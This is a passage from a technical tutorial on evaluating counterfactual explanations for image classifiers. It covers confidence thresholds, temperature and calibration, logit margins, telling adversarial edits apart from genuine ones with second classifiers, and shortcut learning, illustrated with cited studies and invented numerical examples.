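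Alibi returns the accepted edit closest to the original, so confidence scores will tend to cluster near the lower end of the accepted range. A median of 0.96 under the default settings mostly reflects those settings and is weak evidence of how easily the classifier changes its answer. The library also returns the class probabilities before and after the edit, which are all an evaluator needs for the record.

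A less arbitrary threshold can be based on the scores of real images of the target class. In the invented example, 95% of the real green objects scored above 0.80, so 0.80 is a sensible minimum for the edits, and 142 of the 200 attempts (71%) reached it. For a class that is hard to classify, such as an early stage of a disease, real images may typically score 0.7. A threshold of 0.95 would then require edits to show a more extreme case than most real patients have.

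Reaching a confidence threshold, even a well-chosen one, doesn't show that an edit is realistic. In a simple example from *Explaining Black-Box Models through Counterfactuals* (2023), the counterfactual flipped the label and reached the requested confidence but looked nothing like real data from the target class.

### Progressive exaggeration

Instead of settling on one threshold, an evaluator can ask for a whole series of target probabilities and check whether the classifier's output follows. Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*, built an editing program that works this way for classifiers with two classes. It takes an image $x$ and a requested change $\delta$ in the classifier's output $f$, and produces an image $x_\delta$ for which

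$$f(x_\delta) \approx f(x) + \delta$$

To train the program, Singla and colleagues divided the range from 0 to 1 into equal bins and used the bin number as the instruction to a GAN. They also added a penalty for the difference between the requested probability $q$ and the attained probability $p$:

$$q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

The penalty is zero when the attained probability $p$ equals the requested one, and it grows quickly as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. If the request is 0.9 and the edit attains 0.8, the penalty is 0.037. If the edit attains 0.99, the penalty is 0.145, about four times as large for a slightly smaller miss. The penalty therefore strongly discourages overshooting, unlike an objective that maximizes the target probability.

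Singla and colleagues tested the program on classifiers for age and smiling in CelebA and for an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. They plotted the requested probabilities against the attained ones and took the rising trend as evidence that the edits were consistent with the requests. The match was almost perfect for age but weaker for smiling and enlarged hearts. However, a rising trend is a lenient test, as this invented series shows.

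| Requested | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attained | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The classifier's confidence rises at every step, but it differs from the requested confidence by 0.14 on average, and almost all of the rise happens within two steps. Reporting the average and largest differences would reveal this.

Singla and colleagues also asked people to compare two edited versions of the same face. When the versions came from opposite ends of the series, people correctly identified the younger one 94% of the time and the more smiling one 89.5% of the time. For pairs from anywhere in the series, accuracy fell to 73% for age and 66% for smiling, compared with 50% for guessing. The visible effect of a small change in the target probability can be too subtle for viewers to notice, which is another reason not to stop editing as soon as the prediction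 flips.

For the X-rays, Singla and colleagues compared the edits with real images that had similar scores. The edits changed heart size in the expected direction. But among images that scored above 0.9 for an enlarged heart, comparing heart size in the real and edited X-rays gave a $p$-value below 0.01. They concluded that the edits had captured the change in heart size. However, a $p$-value that low normally counts as evidence of a difference, so images with similar scores can still differ in the feature that defines the disease.

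*Explaining the Black-box Smoothly* (Singla, Eslami and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up on chest X-rays, kept the requested probability as an adjustable setting and added a penalty for altering the anatomy or losing devices such as pacemakers. *DISSECT* (2021) points out that the original method finds only one way of changing the answer for each image. If a classifier responds to both hair colour and beards, the series might show only the hair getting darker.

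### Temperature

The target probability also depends on the temperature, a positive number $T$ unrelated to the edit. Many systems divide every logit by $T$ before applying softmax, so the outputs are $\text{softmax}(z/T)$.

Suppose an edited image has logits of 4 for the target class and 1, 0.5 and 0.5 for the other three classes. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials are 54.6, 2.7, 1.6 and 1.6. They add up to 60.6, so the target probability is 54.6 / 60.6 = 0.90. Other temperatures give different probabilities from the same logits.

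| Temperature | Target class | Second class | Third and fourth classes, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.996 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

Changing the temperature doesn't change the order of the classes, so the flip rate stays the same. But with a threshold of 0.80, the edit passes at temperatures of 0.5 and 1 and fails at 2. Temperature also changes the edits made by a search that stops at a fixed target probability. If the losing logits are equal, the target logit must lead them by 3.3 to reach 0.9 at a temperature of 1, and by 6.6 at a temperature of 2, which probably means a larger change to the picture. Readers therefore need to know the temperature to interpret a reported target probability.

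### Why calibration doesn't carry over to edited images

Developers usually choose the temperature to improve calibration. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 90% of the time when its confidence is 0.9. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts $n$ images into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

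$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of images in bin $b$. For example, a bin with an average confidence of 0.95 in which 88% of the answers are right has a gap of 7 percentage points.

The modern concern with calibration goes back to *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), which found that a network's calibration could get worse even as it made fewer mistakes. Temperature scaling, the simplest remedy in the paper, was often the most effective. It chooses the single temperature that best fits the correct labels of images kept out of training.

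Temperature scaling still works well on ordinary test images. In *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025), it reduced a standard network's calibration error from 4.16% to 1.14% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

Temperature scaling works much less well when the images differ from those used to choose the temperature. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested classifiers of satellite images after adding clouds. For one model under fairly heavy cloud, the calibration error was 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after. The temperature was chosen using clear images, so it could not correct for clouds.

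In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested them on images from other places, populations and medical scanners. Adding unrelated pictures of textures to the calibration images, about one for every ten ordinary images, made single classifiers better calibrated on the unfamiliar data but often worse calibrated on ordinary images, so a developer has to decide which matters more.

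These studies tested clouds and new scanners rather than counterfactual edits, so they don't show how large the error is on edited images. Edits are probably a harder case, because calibration describes an average over images that weren't selected for their scores, whereas an editing program searches for images with a high target probability. That search will favour images on which the classifier is overconfident.

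An evaluator has to measure calibration error on the edited images themselves. People can label a random sample of the edits without seeing the classifier's answers, and the evaluator can then compare accuracy with confidence in each bin. Edits near the boundary, such as a half-smile or a colour between green and blue, may have no single correct label. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) suits these cases because it uses the full distribution of people's answers for each image.

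Poor calibration doesn't invalidate the softmax-confidence test, because the test measures the classifier's output. If the target probability rose from 0.01 to 0.93, the edit had a large effect on that output, whether or not 93% of such images show green objects. However, comparing the 0.93 with another classifier's 0.85 as if both used the same scale would be a mistake.

### Alternatives to the raw probability

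The **logit margin** is the target class's logit minus the largest of the others:

$$m = z_t - \max_{j \neq t} z_j$$

The margin is positive when the edit has flipped the answer and zero when two classes tie. It also still distinguishes edits whose probabilities all round to 1.00. In the temperature example, the margin is 4 − 1 = 3.

Margin and probability can rank two edits differently. Suppose edit A has logits of 2, 0, 0 and 0, and edit B has logits of 2, 0.9, −5 and −5, with the target class first in both. B has the higher target probability, 0.75 against 0.71, because only one other class takes a noticeable share of the probability. But A has the larger margin, 2 against 1.1. At a temperature of 0.5, A also has the higher probability, 0.95 against 0.90. A has the larger margin at every temperature, because dividing the logits by the temperature scales all margins by the same factor.

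A margin is hard to interpret on its own, however, because the same margin can correspond to very different target probabilities. With four classes, a margin of 3 means a target probability between 0.87 and 0.95. With 200 classes, the probability could be as low as 0.09. The evaluator should therefore report the counterfactual's margin beside the margins of real target-class images from the same classifier.

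**Logit matching** compares all of an edited image's logits with those of real images. Softmax discards the logits' overall level, since adding the same constant to each one leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose real green objects have average logits of 5 for green and 1, 0 and 2 for red, orange and blue. An edit with logits of 9, 5, 4 and 6 gets the same target probability, 0.93, although every logit is 4 above the real average.

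Jung, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanation Based on Gradual Construction for Deep Networks*, found a similar pattern in handwritten digits. They collected 100 failed edits from an earlier method, which the classifier labelled 0 although they didn't look like zeros to people. These edits generally had higher logits for the digits 1 to 9 than real images that the classifier labelled 0.

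Jung and colleagues' own method repeats two steps until the target probability reaches a threshold, which they set at 0.9 for digits and film reviews and 0.5 for loan data. It first selects the part of the input that most affects the target class, such as a block of 4 by 4 pixels. It then adjusts the selected parts to bring the logits close to the average for 100 real examples of the target class, while keeping the input close to the original.

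To see what logit matching contributed, they also ran the method with only the goal of raising the target probability. To make "one of the best movies of the year" negative, this version replaced "best" with "Feroz", an actor's name. With logit matching, the replacement was "mediocre". The comparison rests on a handful of examples, but it shows that a word can flip the prediction without helping to explain it.

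An evaluator can use the same idea as a measurement:

$$D_{\text{logit}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|z_k(x') - \bar{z}_k\right|$$

where $\bar{z}_k$ is the average logit for class $k$ over real images of the target class. Taking the absolute value for each class is important. In the formula that Jung and colleagues print, the differences are added up first, so a logit that is 3 too high could cancel one that is 3 too low. Real images also differ from their own average, so the evaluator should compute $D_{\text{logit}}$ for a separate set of them and check whether the edits fall within the same range.

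**An ensemble** is a group of classifiers trained for the same task, for example from different random starting points. Roschewitz and colleagues found that averaging the outputs of three classifiers improved calibration on unfamiliar images, especially when they scaled each classifier's temperature first. Disagreement among the classifiers is a useful sign of uncertainty. If three classifiers give an edited image target probabilities of 0.97, 0.94 and 0.31, the spread is more informative than the average of 0.74.

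These numbers also reflect other classifiers, unless the explained classifier is itself an ensemble. They can show that an edit is an uncertain example of the target class, but the flip rate must still come from the explained classifier alone.

### A reporting line

Someone repeating the test needs the classifier's exact version and temperature, the rule for choosing images, the search limits, the threshold and its origin, and the treatment of failures. For the invented example, a complete line would be:

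> The classifier sorts objects in 3D Shapes into four colour classes. We used version 3 of its weights and a temperature of 1. We tried to change 200 held-out red objects, drawn at random (seed 7), to green, with one attempt per object and at most 300 search steps. Before editing, we set the threshold for target probability at 0.80, which 95% of 200 held-out green objects exceeded. The prediction flipped for 168 of the 200 edited objects (84%; 95% interval 78% to 88%), and 142 (71%) reached the threshold. The median target probability rose from 0.01 to 0.89 (middle half 0.69 to 0.96), compared with 0.98 for real green objects. The median logit margin was 2.6 for edits and 4.4 for real green objects. These figures include 14 attempts that produced no image, which we counted as failures with the original image's target probability.

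## Ruling out adversarial and circular success

Very small pixel changes can produce a high target probability. A 64 by 64 colour image has 12,288 brightness values, each between 0 and 255. Suppose that changing any one of them by a single level moves the logit margin for green by 0.0005. Each change alone has a negligible effect, but if a program changes every value by one level in the direction that favours green, the margin rises by 12,288 × 0.0005 ≈ 6.1. A red cylinder that started with a margin of −3 then ends at 3.1. With four classes and equal losing logits, that gives a target probability of 0.88.

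The two pictures look identical to a person, and the cylinder is still red. Its scale and shape are also unchanged, so the edit passes both checks. But it is an adversarial example, useless as an explanation to the person looking at it. Evaluators need further tests to distinguish such an edit from one that actually turned the cylinder green.

### One search, two names

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, notes that Wachter and colleagues' method for finding counterfactuals, which seeks the desired output while staying close to the original, also produces adversarial examples. Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name". Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identified conditions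 under which popular counterfactual and adversarial methods are equivalent, and derived upper bounds on how far apart their solutions can be.

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, conclude that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent and differ only in the meaning of their features. For example, a salary means something to an applicant, unlike a single pixel value. Freiesleben replies that researchers have also built adversarial examples for tabular data in which every feature has a meaning, by altering the features that experts consider irrelevant.

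His own argument for a difference imagines a classifier that is always right. A search can still find counterfactuals for it, such as a 9 that looks much like the original 3. But nothing can fool it, so it has no adversarial examples, and the two can't be the same thing. He draws two distinctions from this. An adversarial example must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual may be classified correctly or not. And a counterfactual must be as close to the original as possible, whereas an adversarial example only has to be close enough. In symbols, a counterfactual $c$ and an adversarial example $a$ for an input $x$ satisfy

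$$c = \arg\min_{x'} d(x, x') \;\text{ subject to }\; f(x') \neq f(x)$$

$$d(x, a) < \epsilon, \qquad f(a) \neq f(x), \qquad f(a) \neq y_{\text{true}}(a)$$

where $f$ gives the classifier's answer, $d$ measures distance, $\epsilon$ is the largest distance allowed and $y_{\text{true}}(a)$ is the label that a human expert would give.

The closeness requirement keeps irrelevant changes out of the explanation. If an explanation uses a nearby input that isn't the closest one, and that input also changes a loan applicant's gender, the applicant will think gender mattered even when it made no difference to the classifier. Freiesleben considers this distinction less important, since an edit slightly larger than necessary can still be a useful explanation.

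Misclassification is the more important one, but it doesn't separate useful edits from useless ones. Take the classifier that changes a face from "blond" to "non-blond" when an edit adds a beard. The hair is still blond, so the new label is wrong, and with a generous enough $\epsilon$ the bearded face counts as an adversarial example under this definition. Yet it may be the most informative edit of all, because a person can see the beard and learn that the classifier responds to it. Evaluators therefore have to ask whether a person can see what changed as well as whether the new label is right:

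| Edit | Can a person see the change? | Is the new label right? |
|---|---|---|
| The cylinder turns green | Yes | Yes |
| The blond man gains a beard | Yes | No |
| Every pixel shifts by one level | No | No |

Only the last of these is an adversarial example in the sense used here.

Freiesleben also explains why a plain search on photographs so often ends in that last row. The training photographs fill a tiny part of the space of possible images, there are few classes, and real images of different classes lie far apart. The nearest input with a different label is therefore probably unlike anything the classifier saw in training, and its answers there are unreliable. Tables of salaries and loans have fewer variables with simpler relations between them, and a distance measure that favours changing only one or two variables usually leaves those relations intact.

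### Confident labels far from the data

Classifiers can also be confident about inputs that people cannot recognise. In 2015, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune generated images of this kind, some of which looked like television static, and well-regarded networks of the time labelled them as familiar objects with more than 99% confidence.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a related result for a large family of networks. A ReLU unit outputs zero for a negative number and passes a positive one through unchanged. A network of these units computes a piecewise linear function: the input space divides into regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input.

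The confidence is high because an input multiplied by a larger and larger number $\alpha$ eventually stays in one region, where each logit grows linearly with $\alpha$. If the largest logit exceeds three other equal logits by $0.5\alpha$, its softmax probability is 0.48 at $\alpha = 2$, 0.98 at 10 and 0.9999 at 20. Temperature scaling only delays this, because the gap still grows without limit after division by a constant.

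The argument holds only if the network is piecewise linear, its inputs can grow without limit, and one logit grows faster than the rest. The third condition fails only in exceptional cases, so the result holds for almost every direction. The second fails for photographs, because their brightness values stop at 255. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that bounded inputs can't produce arbitrarily high confidence. The proof therefore doesn't establish that an edited photograph will get an undeserved 0.99, although the unrecognisable pictures of 2015 showed that this can happen.

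### Scoring an edit with the classifier that guided it

Many editing programs follow the classifier's own gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the target probability. Others learn to edit by training against the classifier, as Oh and colleagues' Born Identity Network did. Reporting the same classifier's target probability as evidence of a good edit is then circular, because the program has already used that number as its training signal or stopping rule.

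The classifier does output 0.88 for the red cylinder with the shifted pixels, and a low flip rate would still reveal a failed search. But the score can't support the claim that the visible change produced the new answer.

*On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent, 2021) tests common evaluation scores on tiny, adversarial-looking edits. It compares a gradient search modelled on that of Wachter and colleagues, a search guided by an auto-encoder, and the paper's own generative method. Among edits that flip the explained classifier, the oracle score is the share that a separately trained classifier also assigns to the target class. The table gives the results for adding or removing makeup in celebrity photographs. The third column multiplies the first two, and a smaller distance means a smaller change.

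| Method | Flip rate | Oracle score | Both classifiers, share of all attempts | Distance from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 96.1% | 82.8% | 79.6% | 147 |
| Search guided by an auto-encoder | 81.1% | 32.8% | 26.6% | 344 |
| Generative method | 99.3% | 89.9% | 89.2% | 684 |

The guided search had a reasonably good flip rate, but the second classifier agreed with only a third of its flips, so most of them probably depended on quirks of the first classifier. Distance would have been an even worse measure of success, since it ranks the generative method last. In one example with digits, the edit was supposed to turn a 7 into a 9, but a version that still looked like a 7 had about a tenth of the distance of one that looked like a 9.

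Scores meant to measure realism did little better. Two that measure how well auto-encoders reconstruct an edited image were nearly equal for the three methods on faces, though slightly better for the gradient search. Fréchet distance, which compares the overall statistics of a network's internal representations of edited and real images, correctly favoured the generative method on faces but favoured the gradient search on handwritten digits.

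In this comparison, the generative method uses one network both to classify and to edit, so it explained a different classifier from the other two methods. Part of its lead may come from that network. Hvilshøj and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and say that they wanted to study the scores rather than find the best method.

### Keeping the edits realistic

One remedy is to produce every edit with a generator, such as a diffusion model trained on real faces. The generator should remove a scatter of one-level pixel changes, because nothing in its training data looks like that. This assumes that a realistic image can't also be adversarial.

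Bender and colleagues tested the generator's contribution on Square, an artificial dataset in which a small square appears on a plain background. Their method, the smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE), flipped the classifier's prediction in 100% of attempts, and a second classifier confirmed 96.1% of the flips. When they removed the generator, the flip rate fell to 48.5% and the second classifier confirmed only 41.4%.

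The generator clearly helped, but it isn't enough to rule out adversarial success. Bender and colleagues point out that a classifier's output also has small accidental bumps among realistic images, which a search for the smallest edit will find. Older methods with the same kind of generator still produced many edits that flipped the original classifier's prediction but not a second classifier's.

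Realism also trades off against the other goals. *Exploring the Trade-off between Plausibility, Change Intensity and Adversarial Power* (Del Ser, Barredo-Arrieta and colleagues, 2022) treats plausibility, the size of the change and its effect on the classifier's output as three separate objectives. Its program returns a range of edits that balance them differently, so a user can see how much plausibility is lost as the target probability rises, which a single edit chosen for its high probability would not show.

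### Making the classifier smoother

Adversarial training trains a classifier to keep the same prediction under small input changes chosen to fool it. An edit that flips the prediction of such a classifier usually has to make a larger change. Hein and colleagues use similar training to lower a network's confidence far from the data, and report that it hardly affects ordinary test error.

But retraining produces a different classifier. If a bank uses the original, an explanation of the retrained one may give reasons that don't apply to the bank's classifier.

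SCE avoids most of this problem by using the robust classifier only to guide the search. This classifier is a copy trained to match the original classifier's outputs (distillation), with adversarial training and other techniques that make its output change more smoothly. The search follows the copy's gradient but stops only when the original classifier's prediction flips. Without the smoothing, the flip rate on Square fell from 100% to 2%.

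The second classifier must also be independent of the copy, or the check becomes circular again. *SCE-LITE-HQ* (Zeid and Bender, 2026) adapts the method to large pretrained image generators and compares several sources for the gradient on a hair-colour task. The second classifier confirmed 44.4% of the flips made with the original classifier's gradient and 86.7% of those made with the smoothed copy's gradient. But the second classifier was also smoothed and was trained in much the same way as the copy, so the comparison favours the copy.

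In the same comparison, SmoothGrad, which averages the original classifier's gradient over noisy versions of the image, reached 80.0% without using the copy. Smoothing therefore probably does help, although it is hard to say by how much.

### Adding random noise

A cheaper test adds a little random noise to the edited image many times and counts how often the target class survives:

$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_k p_k(x' + \varepsilon_i) = t\right]$$

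where $\varepsilon_i$ is the $i$-th sample of noise. The idea is that an adversarial edit lands in a narrow pocket of the target class, and that a nudge will push it out. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* lists a similar property among its conditions for a faithful counterfactual, namely that realistic images close to the edited one should also receive the target class. It doesn't test the condition directly, because nobody knows exactly which neighbouring images are realistic.

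Random noise is a weak test because it rarely points in a harmful direction. In the earlier picture with 12,288 brightness values, shifting every value by one level in the right direction moved the margin by 6.1. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel, and the margin typically moves by only $0.0005 \times \sqrt{12{,}288} \approx 0.06$. The adversarial edit had a margin of 3.1, so it easily passes the random noise test. Random shifts would typically have to be about 56 levels to move the margin by 3.1, and shifts that large would damage any picture.

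Real networks aren't this close to linear, so noise may catch some adversarial edits. It will more reliably catch edits that stopped just across the decision boundary, including genuine ones such as a half-smile. An evaluator should add the same noise to real images of the target class and compare how often the real and edited images keep the target label. If the edited images keep it less often, the edits are fragile, which is worth reporting even when they aren't adversarial.

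### The non-adversarial rate

The most common remedy in recent work is a second classifier. Bender and colleagues distil it from the explained classifier, starting from different random weights, and define the non-adversarial rate as

$$\text{NA} = \frac{\text{edits that flip both classifiers}}{\text{edits that flip the explained classifier}}$$

If 80 of 100 edits flip the explained classifier and 60 of those also flip the second one, the non-adversarial rate is 75%. The test assumes that adversarial patterns depend on one network's weights and won't flip another network's prediction.

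The comparison covers SCE and three earlier diffusion-based methods: ACE, DiME and FastDiME, a faster variant of DiME. The tasks included ordinary faces, faces with a copyright tag that tended to appear with smiles, and tissue slides from Camelyon17, where the tumours all came from one hospital. Each table cell gives the flip rate, then the non-adversarial rate, in per cent.

| Task | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
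|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 99.0 / 98.0 | 100.0 / 91.0 | 100.0 / 78.0 | 81.0 / 92.6 |
| Blond hair | 51.0 / 80.4 | 92.0 / 64.1 | 75.0 / 52.3 | 91.0 / 97.8 |
| Smiling, with tag | 34.0 / 55.9 | 88.5 / 12.4 | 57.5 / 14.8 | 94.0 / 100.0 |
| Smiling, with tag, other network type | 59.0 / 54.6 | 90.0 / 15.6 | 75.0 / 10.7 | 66.5 / 63.9 |
| Square | 3.4 / 100.0 | 31.9 / 28.4 | 24.0 / 36.7 | 100.0 / 96.1 |
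| Tumour in tissue | 56.5 / 29.2 | 93.0 / 44.6 | 77.5 / 60.0 | 53.0 / 100.0 |

A high flip rate can be misleading. In the third row, DiME flipped the classifier in 88.5% of attempts, but the second classifier confirmed only 12.4% of those flips, or about 11% of all attempts.

The non-adversarial rate can mislead too, because it ignores failed attempts. ACE's perfect score on Square comes from the 3.4% of its attempts that flipped. If it made 200 attempts, that is about 7 edits, and the 95% confidence interval for 7 out of 7 runs from 59% to 100%. On the tissue slides, counting failed attempts shrinks SCE's lead over FastDiME from 40 points (100% against 60%) to 6.5 points (53% against 46.5%). The group's later papers therefore also report a non-adversarial flip rate, which *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* defines as the share of all originals whose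 best edit is assigned to the target class by both classifiers.

Three papers from the group report non-adversarial rates for the tissue slides. Each 2026 paper also introduces a method of its own:

| Method | Bender and colleagues | Zeid and Bender | *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 29.2% | 32.8% | 33.6% |
| DiME | 44.6% | 47.8% | 53.2% |
| FastDiME | 60.0% | 36.0% | 38.4% |
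| SCE | 100.0% | 95.3% | 78.9% |
| The paper's new method | | 75.8% | 61.7% |

SCE comes first every time, but its rate varies by 21 points and FastDiME's by 24. Results on faces also vary. When the training data tied blond hair to sex, FastDiME's rate was 68.5% in Zeid and Bender's paper and 28.5% in the other, while DiME's was about 20% in both. SCE reached 98.9% and 96.5% in the two papers, and their new methods reached 100% and 82.7%. On faces without that added link, Zeid and Bender's rates for the older methods were mostly similar to those of 2025, and their new method scored 86.7% for blond hair and 100% for smiling. On Square, *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* reports 93.4% for SCE, 84.3% for its new method and 58.4% for ACE, which had earlier scored 100%.

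Some of this variation probably comes from the second classifier. Hvilshøj and colleagues scored the same digit edits again after rescaling the pixel values and training new classifiers for the new scale. The oracle score for the gradient search fell from 73.4% to 48.3%, while the generative method's score barely changed, from 93.1% to 91.9%. An evaluator should therefore train several such classifiers and report the range of scores.

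It also helps to know how often the two classifiers agree on real images, since disagreement there will lower the rate even for good edits. If the second classifier already assigned the original image to the target class, its answer hasn't flipped. Zeid and Bender's formula excludes such cases by requiring both classifiers' answers to change.

### Adversarial edits that pass

Some adversarial patterns work on many networks. Freiesleben notes that adversarial examples farther from the decision boundary tend to transfer better. Demanding a target probability of 0.99 could therefore help an adversarial edit fool the second classifier too.

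*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* acknowledges that a pattern able to fool every classifier trained on the same data would pass the test. Its example is SCE, the group's own earlier method. In a random sample of face edits, SCE often flipped the classifier's prediction by painting masks and textures that didn't look like part of a real face, and the second classifier accepted them.

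A method can have a high non-adversarial rate and still make large off-target changes. In the same study, a diffusion autoencoder that changed hair colour, sex and makeup together had a rate of 95.4%. The second classifier only confirms the changed prediction, so the evaluator has to check the untargeted attributes separately.

### When the second classifier shares the shortcut

A second classifier distilled from the explained classifier is trained to copy its outputs, so it will normally copy its shortcuts too. An independent classifier trained on the same photographs will often learn the same shortcut, because the shortcut is in the data. Either one will then accept an edit that exploits the shortcut. A classifier trained on balanced data will reject that edit, even when it correctly reveals what the explained classifier responds to.

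In an invented example, a classifier uses both hair colour and beards to decide whether a face is blond. An editing program produces 200 edits that flip its answer to "non-blond". Of these, 80 darken the hair, 100 add a beard, and 20 add only a pattern too faint to see. Classifier A learned from the same photographs as the classifier being explained, while classifier B learned from photographs in which beards and hair colour were unrelated.

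| | B also flips | B does not flip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A also flips | 78 | 96 | 174 |
| A does not flip | 2 | 24 | 26 |
| Total | 80 | 120 | 200 |

The non-adversarial rate is 174 / 200 = 87% with A and 80 / 200 = 40% with B. Someone who used only A might conclude that the edits were sound and that the classifier recognises blond hair properly. Someone who used only B might dismiss 60% of the edits as adversarial, when only 10% were and most of the rejected edits revealed the classifier's main flaw.

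The 96 edits that flipped A but not B are the ones to check for shortcuts. In this example, 92 of them added a beard and 4 contained a faint pattern. Of the 24 edits that flipped neither classifier, 16 contained a faint pattern and 8 added a beard. The counts don't distinguish beards from patterns, so a person has to look at the images in both groups.

An edit that both of the other classifiers reject may still describe the explained classifier accurately, because that classifier may respond to something the others didn't learn, such as a certain kind of wallpaper. Adversarial patterns may also reflect something the classifier learned. Freiesleben describes a theory from Ilyas and colleagues that these patterns consist of features that predict the label in the training data but that people don't use. If the theory is right, the classifier can rely partly on a faint pattern, which fails as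 an explanation because nobody can see or name it.

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* uses rejections by a classifier like B to extend the training data. When such a classifier, trained without the shortcut, finds that an edit changed only an irrelevant feature, the repair procedure adds the edited image to the training data with its original label. For example, an image of a bearded man whose hair is still blond is added as "blond", so the retrained classifier is less likely to treat the beard as evidence.

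## What the two checks show about the classifier's reasons

Suppose the edited cylinder passes both checks, so that the only change in the picture is the cylinder's hue, from red to green, and the target probability rises from 0.007 to 0.930. Then the hue affected this classifier's answer for this picture. We can conclude this without statistics because a trained classifier normally returns the same output for the same input, so only the change in hue can account for the difference in output.

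*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) treats the classifier as a causal model and describes a counterfactual as a claim about what would have happened if something had been different, "all else being equal". This claim is only about the classifier. If shrinking the ventricles in a brain scan changes the classifier's output from "Alzheimer's disease" to "normal", the change shows what the classifier responds to but doesn't show what causes the disease.

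The preservation check covers only the listed attributes, so an evaluator rarely knows that nothing else changed. On a screen, pure green is more than three times as bright as pure red, so recolouring the cylinder from red to green also brightens it, even if its scale and shape stay the same. A classifier that responds to the object's brightness could therefore pass both checks. To test for this, the evaluator can darken the green until it is as bright as the original red. If the classifier still predicts green, the extra brightness didn't cause the prediction.

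### A stronger factor that the edit leaves alone

An edit that changes one factor also can't show how much the others matter. Take an invented classifier that sorts pictures into "green object" and "other". It uses the object's hue $h$, which runs from 0 for red to 1 for green, and the greenness of the background $b$, which also runs from 0 to 1. The logit for "green object" is

$$z = 5(h + 3b - 2)$$

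and the logit for "other" is always 0, so the target probability is $1/(1+e^{-z})$.

For a red object in a room with $b = 0.6$, the logit is −1 and the probability is 0.27. Changing $h$ from 0 to 1 raises the logit to 4 and the probability to 0.98. The background stays the same, so the edit passes both checks. Yet the background has three times the weight of the hue. The same edit also has very different results in other rooms:

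| Background $b$ | Red object | After changing $h$ to 1 | After changing $b$ to 1 instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 0.6 | 0.27 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The classifier outputs "other" for a red object whenever the background $b$ is below 2/3. The hue edit flips this output only when $b$ is above 1/3, which is half of these cases if the backgrounds of red objects are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Setting $b$ to 1 flips the output in all of them.

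In the first row, the hue edit fails the softmax-confidence test even though it raises the logit by 5, as it does everywhere else. A failed flip therefore doesn't show that the classifier ignores the factor.

To measure how far a factor is sufficient for the answer, the evaluator calculates the share of negative cases that an edit turns positive. To measure how far it is necessary, the evaluator starts with positive cases and removes the factor. Among green objects that this classifier labels correctly, changing the hue back to red removes the label in half the cases, and setting $b$ to 0 removes it in all of them. *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces* (Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues, 2022) computes sufficiency and necessity scores for classifiers of face attributes, to explain each classifier as a whole rather than one decision.

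These shares depend on the inputs as well as the classifier. If every real room had a background between 0.55 and 0.65, no realistic change of background would flip the answer for a red object, while the hue edit would flip it every time. The background would hardly affect the classifier's answers in practice, even though it would still have three times the weight.

### When the failed check is the finding

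An edit can also fail the preserved-attributes check because the classifier uses the attribute that changed. When Bender and colleagues applied their program SCE to a blond-hair classifier, some edits changed the hair colour and others changed features that make a face look male or female. If the classifier also responds to beards, rejecting an edit for adding a beard would hide that shortcut.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) shows a similar case, in which an edit from "not smiling" to "smiling" leaves the mouth unchanged and makes a watermark more visible. The study calls this a "false counterfactual" because the feature that defines the class didn't change. The edit may still be a true explanation, since it suggests that the classifier relies on the watermark.

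Bender and colleagues argue that a poor-looking edit that clearly and correctly reveals the features a classifier uses is better than a good-looking one that doesn't. They also prefer one clear change to the smallest total change, as with the face on the border between "smiling" and "serious". The hue-and-background classifier supports this second preference. At $b = 0.6$, the smallest edit that reaches the decision boundary adds 0.02 to the hue and 0.06 to the background, amounts that match the weights perfectly but are too small for anyone to see.

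The case for isolating one factor is that an edit which darkens the hair and adds a beard doesn't show which of them changed the answer. However, insisting that each factor flip the answer on its own can miss both of them. Here are invented results for a classifier that responds to the two equally:

| Face | Logit for "non-blond" | Target probability |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −4 | 0.02 |
| Dark hair only | 0 | 0.50 |
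| Beard only | 0 | 0.50 |
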